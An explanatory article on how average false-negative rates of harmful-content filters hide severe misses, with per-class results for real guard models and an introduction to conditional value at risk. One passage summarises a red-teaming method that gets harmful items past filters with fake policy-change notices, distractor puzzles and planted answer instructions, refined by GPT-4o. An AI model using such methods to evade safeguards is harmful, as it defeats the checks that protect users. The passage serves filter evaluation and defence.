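# Training harmful-content classifiers with conditional value at risk, and what average false-negative rates hide

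## What does a harmful-content filter's false-negative rate measure?

A harmful-content classifier is a model that scores text for harm so that a system can block text whose score passes a threshold. Companies that run chatbots and social platforms use these classifiers, also called filters, guardrails or moderation models, because they have far too much traffic for people to read. Developers usually train a filter to minimize its average error, and then judge it by average error rates too. A rare class of request barely affects an average, so a filter can have an excellent error rate and still let through half of the requests for help with, say, a weapon meant to kill thousands. One possible alternative is to train the filter to minimize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction of cases.

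### From a text to a decision

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes external guardrails as systems that assess a language model's inputs and outputs without changing the model. Some filters cover only one of the two. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind filter that checks users' prompts, but not the model's answers, for requests for help with cyberattacks. The filter is a probe, a small model that takes as input the internal activations of Gemini, Google's language model, rather than the text. Gemini computes these activations anyway while processing the prompt, so running the probe takes very little extra compute.

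A harmful-content filter typically outputs a number. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, such as harassment, hate and self-harm instructions. It also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category and one overall flag. In the worked example in *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and under 0.003 for everything else, and violence is the only category flagged. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

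Other filters output a word. *DARWIN* (2026), which compares several guard models, lists the rules for turning their output into a decision. Llama Guard 3 generates the label "safe" or "unsafe". For ShieldGemma, the rule is to compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, which implicitly sets a threshold of one half.

The general rule is simple. Son, Baek and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, write it for social-media moderation as

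$$f(x) = 1 \text{ if } m(x) > \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $m(x)$ is the model's score for the text $x$, $\tau$ is the threshold, and 1 means that the system filters the text out. They also warn that scores from different detectors are often not comparable: 0.42 could be a high enough threshold for one kind of content and too low for another.

### Two kinds of error

A filter can go wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful item that the filter lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless item that it blocks. Each has its own rate:

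$$\text{false-negative rate} = \frac{\text{misses}}{\text{all harmful items}}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{all harmless items}}.$$

Recall is one minus the false-negative rate, the share of harmful items that the filter catches.

Because the denominators are separate, the ratio of harmful to harmless traffic affects neither rate. Textbooks rightly count this as an advantage, but it can mislead here because the false-negative rate still depends heavily on which harmful items are in the test set.

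Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt once its unsafe score reaches 0.43, with a second setting of 0.35 for use where higher recall is needed. Other papers choose the threshold to give a fixed rate of false alarms. For some of its comparisons, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on Anthropic's filters, sets each filter's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in the WildChat dataset, then counts how many attacks get past.

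Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The false-negative rate gets weight 5, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic gets 50, and the false-positive rate on innocent security questions that resemble attacks gets 2. They want the filter almost never to flag an ordinary user, but they accept an occasional false alarm for someone asking how a famous breach worked. The weights reflect a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and different weights would give the same probe a different threshold and false-negative rate. A filter's false-negative rate is therefore not very informative without its false-positive rate.

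### What average-loss training minimises

Developers set the threshold last, after they have trained the model that produces the scores, and they need labelled examples for that training. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a loop of de-identified real-world data, active learning (which picks out the items most worth labelling), expert annotation and synthetic examples.

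A loss is a number for how bad the model's output is on one example. The most natural choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Its mean over a whole dataset is the error rate, and its mean over the harmful items alone is the false-negative rate. Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model $f$ with the smallest mean loss over the $n$ training examples:

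$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of the text $x_i$ and $\ell$ is the loss. Every example has the same weight, $1/n$.

Developers cannot train a neural network by minimising the zero-one loss directly. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A tiny change in the parameters usually flips no decisions, so the loss stays the same and there is no direction to follow. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) notes that the derivative of the zero-one loss is zero wherever it exists. Developers therefore minimise a smooth surrogate loss and apply the threshold afterwards.

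The usual surrogate is cross-entropy. If the filter gives a text the probability $p$ of being harmful, the loss is $-\ln p$ when the text is harmful and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is harmless. A harmful text that scores 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, one that scores 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that scores 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Kramár and colleagues train their probes this way, and Islam and colleagues use cross-entropy on safe and unsafe labels as one part of a larger training loss. The loss is larger for confident misses than for narrow ones, but it has no term for what the text is about, so a missed insult has the same loss as a missed text about a nerve agent with the same score.

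Does a low cross-entropy guarantee few wrong decisions? Up to a point. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, prove a bound on a model's excess error rate, meaning its error rate minus the lowest one attainable. If the family of models under consideration contains the best possible predictor, then

$$\text{excess error rate} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess cross-entropy}}.$$

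Both sides of the bound are averages over all the data. If training reduced the excess cross-entropy to 0.0001, which would be very good, the bound would still allow an excess error rate of about 1.4%. That is seven times the size of a class that makes up 0.2% of the data, so the bound alone does not rule out a filter that misses that whole class.

The same arithmetic applies to the average loss in training. If 9,000 of the harmful training examples are everyday abuse and 20 concern mass-casualty weapons, cutting the loss by 0.01 on each of the 9,000 lowers the mean exactly as much as cutting it by 4.5 on each of the 20. A cut of 4.5 is nearly the whole difference in loss between a score of 0.01 and a perfect score. A network flexible enough to fit every training example can make both improvements, at least on the training data. Developers can also change the mix of examples before training.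 In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) cut down dominant topics such as violent crime to balance their training set.

### The weight of a class

Suppose the harmful test items fall into classes, and write $\pi_c$ for class $c$'s share of them and $\text{FNR}_c$ for the false-negative rate within the class. Then the pooled false-negative rate, the one that counts all harmful items together, is

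$$\text{FNR} = \sum_c \pi_c \, \text{FNR}_c .$$

A filter's false-negative rate is an average of its rates on each class, weighted by class frequency. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) notes that pooled ("micro") measures favour big classes and that poor results on small classes barely affect them. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 items in classes of 50, 30 and 20. The filter-like model in that example gets half of the smallest class wrong, yet its pooled recall is 80.0%. The unweighted mean of the three class recalls ("macro" recall) is 74.4%.

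The frequencies in question are those of the test set, and whoever assembled the test set chose them, on purpose or not. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse, draws 200 harmful prompts from two sources and sorts them into the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard 3. Of the 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a purpose-built safety benchmark, 10 concern indiscriminate weapons. Of the 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, none do, and 46 fall under hate, sexual content or child sexual exploitation. A filter that missed every weapons prompt would lose 7.6 percentage points of pooled recall on the SORRY-Bench prompts and nothing whatever on the LMSYS ones. (The sample is small, with a cap on each category, so it is no estimate of how often real users ask about weapons.)

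Reporting each class separately avoids the problem only to the extent that the classes separate more severe harms from less severe ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weights filter, has separate classes for weaponising chemical agents, enhancing pathogens and designing nuclear weapons, as well as for harassment, fraud and disinformation. OpenAI's 13 categories have no equivalent of the first three. The closest is "illicit/violent", which covers advice on illicit acts with any reference to violence or to procuring a weapon. A false-negative rate for that category would again be an average over requests whose possible consequences differ enormously.

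### Severity

*Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines the risk of a harmful event as a function of the magnitude of the harm and its likelihood. A false-negative rate measures only likelihood. Assessing risk also requires a separate number for severity, meaning how much damage one miss of a given kind could do.

A filter's score reflects its confidence that a text is harmful, so a score of 0.99 doesn't mean the harm is severe. Yin and colleagues observe that most filters classify text as safe or unsafe and at most add a category. They wrote rubrics with four levels of harm for 11 topics and had experts use them to label a test set. An answer about bombs, for instance, might be a discussion of why bombing is wrong or a detailed guide with links to supplies. The probability that filters gave to "unsafe" correlated only weakly with the level of harm.

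Severity scales do exist. Microsoft sets the default text filter in its model catalogue to block anything at medium severity or above. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on safety training, grades answers on four levels defined by severity and likelihood together. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific dangers, rates each query from 1 to 5 and uses the rating as a multiplier in its harm score. *MME-Safety* (2026) scores harm from 0 to 10, with 7 to 10 reserved for lethal or catastrophic consequences. These scales suit grading, but their range is narrow. On a ten-point scale, a catastrophe can count for at most ten times as much as the mildest harm, and it is hard to believe that anyone would accept that ratio between mass deaths and insults.

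### Two invented filters

A hypothetical test set of 10,000 harmful requests in three classes shows how far the frequency and severity of a filter's misses can diverge. Filters A and B receive the same requests, and both block the same share of harmless traffic.

| Class of harm | Requests | Severity of one miss | Filter A: misses | Filter B: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday abuse | 9,000 | 1 | 180 (2.0%) | 150 (1.7%) |
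| Serious crime | 980 | 20 | 49 (5.0%) | 49 (5.0%) |
| Mass-casualty help | 20 | 10,000 | 10 (50%) | 15 (75%) |
| All | 10,000 | | 239 (2.39%) | 214 (2.14%) |

Filter B is better than A by the pooled false-negative rate, 2.14% against 2.39%. It catches 30 more pieces of everyday abuse than A but 5 fewer requests for help with mass killing, so it misses 25 fewer items overall. The mass-casualty class has a weight of 0.002 in the pooled rate, so missing all 20 of its requests would add only 0.2 percentage points.

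Now weigh each miss by its severity and divide by the number of harmful requests. For A this gives

$$\frac{180 \times 1 + 49 \times 20 + 10 \times 10{,}000}{10{,}000} = \frac{101{,}160}{10{,}000} \approx 10.1,$$

and for B the total is 151,130, or about 15.1 per request. On mean severity B is half as bad again as A. The macro average, with equal weight for each class, also favours A: its mean false-negative rate over the three classes is 19.0%, against 27.2% for B.

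The severities are assumptions. Nobody has measured whether one miss in the rarest class does 10,000 times the damage of one insult, and the size of the gap between 10.1 and 15.1 depends almost entirely on that figure. The ranking of the two filters is much less sensitive to it. They miss equally many serious crimes, but A misses 30 more cases of everyday abuse and B misses 5 more of mass-casualty help, so A does better whenever one of the rare misses is more than 6 times as severe as one of the common ones. A short severity scale can reverse that ranking. With a severity of 1 for everyday abuse and 5 for mass-casualty help, the ends of the scale in *SciHazard*, B has the lower total on those two classes, 225 to A's 230. If mass-casualty help is given a severity of 10 instead, A has the lower total, 280 to B's 300.

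The class sizes and the numbers of misses are also invented. The example shows that a filter can have a lower average false-negative rate while doing worse on the content where a miss does the most damage. It isn't evidence that any real filter behaves like B, which would have to be measured.

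## Do average false-negative rates hide severe misses in real filters?

Published results for real filters provide good evidence that average false-negative rates hide large differences between classes of content. There is only limited evidence that filters miss the most dangerous content more often, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

### What a public ranking averages

Someone choosing a filter would probably start with a public ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an undated comparison that the testing company made with the chipmaker NVIDIA, covers 7,232 prompts from three open datasets: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The headline figure is average F1, with average recall next. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

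$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Each dataset counts for a third of the average. This stops ToxicChat from dominating but gives individual prompts unequal weights. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and ToxicChat has about 356 (7% of its total), so a miss in XSTest lowers a filter's average recall 1.8 times as much as a miss in ToxicChat, whatever the two prompts are about. There is no breakdown by class of harm, although Artificial Analysis advises buyers with high-stakes uses to care more about recall on the harms in their own field than about the overall F1.

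### Gaps between classes

In *POLY-GUARD*, the broadest class-by-class comparison, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 19 filters on more than 100,000 items in eight domains. They extracted over 1,000 rules from the published policies of platforms, employers and regulators, and had language models with weak safety training write blatant and subtle violations of each rule. They then used a second prompt to turn each violation into a harmless text with as few changes as possible. The resulting test is hard and has roughly as many harmless items as harmful ones.

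Kang and colleagues' Instagram domain has 17,064 items in 23 classes of harm. They report an average F1 across 19 filters of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The filter-by-filter results in their appendix average about 0.644 and 0.243, but the gap is large either way. It also appears within individual filters, so it isn't a result of averaging good filters with poor ones. LLM Guard, which runs on GPT-4o and has the best overall F1 on Instagram (0.769), scores 0.894 on hate speech and 0.473 on identity misrepresentation. NVIDIA's Aegis Permissive, with an overall F1 of 0.603, scores 0.894 and 0.128.

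F1 mixes misses with false alarms, so a low score need not mean many misses. Here it mostly does. Over the whole social-media domain the filters' average precision is 0.701 and their average recall only 0.479, which means that they let through more than half of the harmful items. (These are results at default settings, and a lower threshold would catch more.)

Some of the gaps exist because the filter wasn't designed to detect that class, rather than because it was trained badly. Kang and colleagues found that OpenAI's multimodal moderation service caught 46.9% of the harmful cybersecurity items but only 0.1% of the harmful items in the code domain, which are about insecure or discriminatory programs. None of OpenAI's 13 categories covers such programs. A company that relied on the service to catch them would have a serious problem, but changing the training loss wouldn't fix it, because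 the training labels don't include that class.

With that reservation, average false-negative rates do hide large gaps between classes in nearly every filter that Kang and colleagues tested, including the strong ones.

### Averages that stay level while something gets worse

An average can also mislead over time. Kang and colleagues compared successive versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of filters, on the Instagram items. Between version 3 (the 8-billion-parameter model) and version 4 the average F1 went up, and several classes went down:

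| Instagram class | F1, Llama Guard 3 (8B) | F1, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 23 classes | 0.575 | 0.605 |
| Platform abuse | 0.217 | 0.440 |
| Graphic violence | 0.311 | 0.546 |
| Extremism | 0.516 | 0.589 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0.744 | 0.694 |
| Human trafficking | 0.700 | 0.592 |
| Violent threats | 0.679 | 0.554 |

A developer who upgraded based on the average score would have gotten a lower score on child exploitation, trafficking and threats. The score on extremism improved, so these results don't show that new versions generally get worse on the most serious classes. We also can't tell from the F1 scores alone whether version 4 misses more threats or flags more harmless posts about threats.

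OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) provides a cleaner example because it reports counts of misses. OpenAI gave its image generator prompts designed to produce forbidden images, once in the ordinary mode and repeatedly in a "thinking" mode that reasons before generating an image. A grading model judged every image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. Overall, 99.1% of images in the ordinary mode and 99.2% in thinking mode were either harmless or caught by the filters.

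The filters missed about three times as large a share of forbidden images in thinking mode (58 of 464, or 12.5%) as in ordinary mode (27 of 685, or 3.9%). The overall figure stayed level because forbidden images made up only 6.7% of the thinking model's output before filtering, against 22.0% in ordinary mode. The two modes were therefore about equally safe for users on these prompts, and OpenAI can fairly report that, but the 99% figure alone doesn't show that one of the two defences had become much weaker. The counts also pool every category of violation, from violence to sexual content, so they don't show how severe the 58 misses were.

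Something similar can happen when the filter itself doesn't change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes like the one Google DeepMind built for Gemini. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model that supplies the activations without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 such tests, AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, never changed by more than 0.0058. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the tests, and in the worst case rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

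If an update adds 0.2 to every score, the prompts stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but many harmless prompts now score above the threshold. Shire and Kim's results are mainly about false alarms and don't show which class a filter misses. Still, a shift in the other direction would put harmful prompts below the threshold, also without changing AUROC.

### Are the most dangerous classes the weakest?

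The results that look worst for filters come from OpenAI's moderation model. OpenAI reports the model's AUPRC for each category, from tests run in September 2024. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes a filter's precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 1. Six of the categories are broad, and each of these has at least one narrower, usually more serious subcategory.

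| Broad category | AUPRC | Subcategory | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening | 0.711 |
| Sexual | 0.950 | Minors | 0.872 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent | 0.725 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Instructions | 0.673 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic | 0.822 |

Every subcategory scores lower than its parent, including self-harm intent, at 0.826. These lower scores could reflect real weakness, but AUPRC also falls when a class is rarer, even if the filter is no worse at recognising it. Suppose a filter catches 80% of a class and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If the class makes up 10% of the test set, 90% of the flags are correct. If it makes up 1%, only 45% are. Threatening harassment is presumably rarer than harassment. The gap between them is large enough that real weakness may well explain part of it, but the table can't establish this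 because OpenAI doesn't give the number of examples in each category.

On Kang and colleagues' Instagram items, filters tend to do better on the severe harms than on the milder ones. The average F1 over all filters and classes is about 0.46, and child sexual exploitation (0.57), violent threats (0.53) and extremism (0.50) all score above it. The three lowest classes are identity misrepresentation (0.24), platform abuse (0.33) and violations of intellectual property and brand rules (0.33). Developers have presumably worked hardest on the harms that people worry about most. The average therefore hides weakness on classes such as trademark violations, which is a nuisance for the platform but not the danger that filters A and B illustrate.

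Results for chatbots themselves are mixed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives results by class for an AI agent on hard conversations modelled on real traffic, not counting the filters around it. The agent did worse on the graver kind of hate, answering safely in 92.6% of conversations involving non-violent hate and 89.1% of those involving threatening hate. But it did better on the graver kind of illicit act, with 82.6% for non-violent acts and 93.3% for violent ones. OpenAI's earlier model o3 also did worse on threatening hate and better on violent illicit acts.

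The results are more worrying when researchers separate harmful instructions from offensive language. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested four general-purpose language models as moderators. In one test, they scored the models' verdicts against a single pooled label, safe or unsafe. In another, the models judged each text against one criterion at a time: offensive wording, hostile intent, or "actionable facilitation", meaning that the text contains usable methods or steps. On X-Sensitive, a dataset that covers drugs, sexual content and self-harm, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 0.94 on the pooled label but only 0.20 on actionable facilitation.

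Gemini's accuracy on actionable facilitation was still 0.98, which is possible only because such texts are rare. If the model misses four fifths of them and is wrong on just 2% of all texts, they can't be more than about 2.5% of the dataset. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a pooled recall of 0.78, lower than Gemini's, but caught 99% of the facilitating texts. It also raised many false alarms, which lowered its accuracy to 0.79. Choosing between the two by pooled recall would therefore have favored Gemini, even though it missed most of the facilitating texts.

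This is probably the closest published match to the invented filters, but its labels are not very reliable. Zhang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1, score each text on six factors, then used fixed rules to turn the scores into labels. On a different dataset, the facilitation labels agreed with labels derived from human annotations 70% of the time. The criteria also overlap in practice, so a real filter might still block a text for its wording even if it failed to detect the steps in it. And a text with usable steps about drugs is much less dangerous than one about a pathogen.

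Kang and colleagues also have direct evidence that filters can perform best on more severe content, at least under attack. They took five of the strongest filters and appended text to harmful items to get the items past them. Some additions were fake announcements of a policy change that would allow the item, some were brain-teasers meant to distract the filter, and some were instructions on what to answer. GPT-4o then repeatedly rewrote the additions based on the filter's responses.

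The relevant domain is built on the EU AI Act, with 2,700 queries and 2,700 conversations in 27 classes. Eight of the classes are practices that the Act prohibits, such as subliminal manipulation. Others, such as biased insurance decisions and market manipulation, are subject to looser rules. Attacks worked significantly less often on the prohibited practices for all five filters. WildGuard, a filter from the Allen Institute for AI, let through 31.5% of the attacked items across the domain but almost none in the prohibited classes. Kang and colleagues suggest that prohibited practices are easier to recognise, and that developers do less to harden filters against attacks on the milder ones. Both explanations are plausible, and both could apply to weapons. A request for help with nerve gas, for example, is easy to recognise as harmful. If so, ordinary training may already make filters strongest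 where a miss does the most harm, and a tail-averse method would have less to correct.

The attacks used only items that all five filters had caught beforehand. This excluded anything a filter missed without an attack, and those are the misses that a false-negative rate counts. The result therefore shows how reliably filters still catch severe content under attack, but not how much they miss without one. "Severe" here also means prohibited by a regulation on AI products, which is only loosely related to how many people could die.

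The claim that averages hide the worst misses in the most dangerous classes is therefore unproven. The Instagram and attack results are evidence against it as a general rule, while the facilitation results give it some support. None of them measures help with mass-casualty weapons separately.

### OpenAI's biology filter

Some figures do exist for content close to that class. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as potentially able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and put a two-stage filter around it. A small, fast classifier decides whether a text is about biology at all. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides where it falls in a taxonomy of biological threats, and so whether the user may see it. OpenAI reports these results:

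| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology or not | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology or other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

It is tempting to multiply the recalls. A dangerous text has to trigger both stages before the system blocks it, and 0.960 × 0.838 is about 0.80, which would mean that the filter misses a fifth of dangerous requests. But the correct product is

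$$P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{dangerous}) = P(\text{stage 1 flags} \mid \text{dangerous}) \times P(\text{stage 2 flags} \mid \text{dangerous and flagged by stage 1}),$$

and the published figures are estimates of neither factor. OpenAI measured the topic classifier on a sample resembling ordinary traffic, with machine-made labels, and chose its threshold to reach a recall of at least 0.95 on biology of every kind. Most of that is presumably harmless. The classifier could recognise 96% of all biology and 99% of weapons-related biology, or 70% of it if attackers disguise what they are asking.

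OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set of examples. The set includes jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk research, all labelled by biology experts. Recall is probably higher than 0.838 on plain requests for help with a weapon, but it could be lower on new jailbreaks.

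Even two rates measured on the same items can mislead when multiplied, because filters tend to miss the same things. In OpenAI's image system, either of two layers can block an image, so a forbidden image gets through only if both miss it. OpenAI found that in the ordinary mode, the layer that reads prompts missed 22.8% of the forbidden images and the layer that inspects images missed 12.7%. Both layers missed 3.9% of the images, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent.

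A miss by the biology filter would also not lead straight to a catastrophe. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer, so it has several chances to catch a request. The agent itself often declines, and it gave safe answers to 87.9% of the hardest prompts that testers with relevant PhDs could devise. OpenAI expects that a real attacker would need weeks or months of persistent questions, which leaves time to ban the account. But an attacker can rephrase a blocked question and try again, which a per-item rate doesn't take into account.

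A more basic problem is that the monitor's recall is itself an average. Its positive class combines weaponisation requests, which have hardly any legitimate use (evading the screening of DNA orders, for example), with "high-risk dual use" help that could serve vaccine research as well as a weapon. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the test set, so suppose it had 1,000 positives, 100 of them weaponisation requests. The recall would be 0.838 whether the monitor missed 162 borderline dual-use questions and caught every weaponisation request, or missed all 100 weaponisation requests and 62 dual-use ones.

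The precision of 0.647 has a similar weakness. About 35 of every 100 texts the monitor flagged were not in the dangerous class, but the test set is full of borderline cases, so the share of wrongly blocked texts in real use could be quite different. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous texts.

### Class scores in OpenAI's later system cards

OpenAI's later system cards report many results by class, but most are for the chatbot, not the filter. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates how often the model would break each content policy on a sample of realistic traffic. For harassment, 99.9534% of outputs would comply, so about 466 in a million would not. The denominator is all outputs, including answers about recipes and homework, which makes such figures nearly useless for rare harms. If one conversation in a million asked for help with a mass-casualty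 weapon, and the model helped every time, its score for that class would be 99.9999%, much better than its score for harassment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, reports the share of safe responses in each harm category on difficult conversations where earlier models had fallen short, with separate jailbreak tests for biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI ran these tests without the surrounding filters and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The rates are reasonable for comparing two models on one class, but they don't measure how much of that class gets past the whole system.

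Results for the filters are sparser. In the image generator's card, OpenAI describes a test on 772 images in the biological-risk category but reports only that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text filters. GPT-5.4 Thinking has a two-stage cybersecurity filter modelled on the biology one, with a taxonomy of three levels: low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use, and harmful actions such as deploying malware or stealing data. OpenAI's description of that filter gives neither recall nor precision. The second stage already assigns texts to these levels, so OpenAI would need only a test set with expert labels, like the four-level one that Yin and colleagues made for BingoGuard, to report the stage's misses at each level.

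## What is conditional value at risk, and what makes it coherent?

A developer who knows which harmful requests a filter misses, and has assigned a severity to each, can combine those losses into a single figure in more than one way. For the invented filter A, the mean loss is 10.1 per harmful request. The maximum is 10,000, and it would be the same whether the filter missed one mass-casualty request or all 20. Conditional value at risk lies between the mean and the maximum, depending on how large a tail of worst cases the developer chooses.

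$L$ is the loss on a random harmful request, which equals the request's severity if the filter misses it and 0 if the filter blocks it. $L$ doesn't include false alarms, so the comparisons below assume, as before, that the filters block the same share of harmless traffic.

### Value at risk and the average beyond it

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss exceeded in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

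$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{x : P(L > x) \le \alpha\}.$$

Filter A has 59 losses greater than 1 (49 missed serious crimes and 10 missed mass-casualty requests), which is 0.59% of the 10,000 requests. More than 1% of its losses are greater than 0. Its VaR at $\alpha = 1\%$ is therefore 1, the severity of an insult.

That figure is alarming in a safety report, because it would still be 1 if each mass-casualty miss had a severity of ten million. VaR marks where the tail begins and doesn't depend on how bad the losses beyond that point are. It can even rank two options in the wrong order. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024), a survey of risk measures, compares two decisions whose losses have the same mean and standard deviation. Losses from the first can reach 1, while losses from the second never exceed 1/3. At a tail fraction of 20%, the first decision has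 the lower VaR, 0.106 against 0.122, even though its average loss over the worst 20% of cases is much higher, 0.404 against 0.230.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is that average over the worst fraction $\alpha$. In symbols, it is the mean of VaR over all the smaller tail fractions:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

At $\alpha = 100\%$, CVaR equals the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the maximum. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk, or superquantile. Many papers, including Royset's, use $\alpha$ for the fraction of cases outside the tail, so a 1% tail is $\alpha = 0.99$ in their notation.

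With a finite list of requests, the tail often ends partway through a group of equal losses. At $\alpha = 1\%$, filter A's tail has 100 requests: the 10 missed mass-casualty requests, the 49 missed serious crimes, and 41 of the 180 missed pieces of everyday abuse. So

$$\text{CVaR}_{1\%} = \frac{10 \times 10{,}000 + 49 \times 20 + 41 \times 1}{100} = \frac{101{,}021}{100} \approx 1{,}010.$$

Royset notes that people sometimes confuse CVaR with the average of all losses of at least VaR, which is 423 for A, or with the average of all losses strictly above VaR, which is 1,712 for A. Both are correct only when no group of equal losses sits at the boundary. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended CVaR to losses of this kind, which come up whenever the data are a finite sample.

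### Four axioms

Many other formulas also turn a list of losses into a single number, and some give absurd results. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, a finance paper, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure $\rho$ should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) presents these axioms for losses rather than gains, as follows.

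- Monotonicity: if $L \le L'$ in every case, then $\rho(L) \le \rho(L')$. A filter that blocks everything its predecessor blocked, and one request more, cannot have a higher risk.
- Translation: $\rho(L + c) = \rho(L) + c$ for any constant $c$. If every request also costs two units to process, the risk goes up by two.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(kL) = k\rho(L)$ for any $k \ge 0$. A developer can count severity in dollars or in thousands of dollars without changing which filter has the lower risk.
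- Subadditivity: $\rho(L + L') \le \rho(L) + \rho(L')$. The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Positive homogeneity is the most disputed of these properties. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) notes that some authors find it too restrictive, and that this led to a wider family, the convex risk measures. The usual complaint is that a loss ten times as large can be more than ten times as bad. This complaint has some merit for a bank that measures losses in money, but less for a filter, because the developer chooses the severities and can give the larger harm a number more than ten times as high.

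Subadditivity matters when people divide up responsibility. Imagine that three teams look after filter A, one for each class of harm, and that each team reports the risk from its own class. Management would like to add up the reports and be sure that the total risk is no higher. VaR gives no such assurance. The loss on any request is the sum of an abuse loss, a crime loss and a mass-casualty loss, at most one of which is above zero. At $\alpha = 0.5\%$ the figures are:

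| Losses of filter A | Share of requests missed | VaR at 0.5% | CVaR at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday abuse alone | 1.80% | 1 | 1 |
| Serious crime alone | 0.49% | 0 | 19.6 |
| Mass-casualty help alone | 0.10% | 0 | 2,000 |
| Sum of the three | | 1 | 2,020.6 |
| All losses together | 2.39% | 20 | 2,016 |

The crime team misses 0.49% of requests, slightly less than the 0.5% tail, so its VaR is zero. The mass-casualty team's VaR is also zero. Together the two teams miss 0.59% of requests, which is more than the tail, and the VaR of the whole filter is 20, although the three teams' VaRs add up to 1. The CVaR of the whole filter is 2,016, slightly less than the sum of the three teams' CVaRs, as subadditivity requires.

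The same defect leads to riskier choices when someone minimises VaR instead of just reporting it. In Royset's example, an investor divides a million dollars between two independent investments, each of which loses two dollars per dollar invested with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains one. Minimising VaR at a tail fraction of 10% puts all the money in one investment, which leaves a 10% chance of losing two million dollars. Minimising CVaR instead splits the money evenly, which reduces that chance to 1%.

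### CVaR as a minimum

Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the tail first, and the tail changes whenever the filter does. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, had earlier introduced a way to calculate VaR and minimise CVaR at the same time. It rests on the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha} E\big[(L - t)_+\big] \right\},$$

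where $(L - t)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $t$, or zero if it doesn't.

To see why it holds, raise $t$ by a tiny amount $\epsilon$. The first term goes up by $\epsilon$. In every case where the loss is above $t$, the excess goes down by $\epsilon$, so the second term falls by $\epsilon \, P(L > t)/\alpha$. The slope of the whole expression is therefore

$$1 - \frac{P(L > t)}{\alpha}.$$

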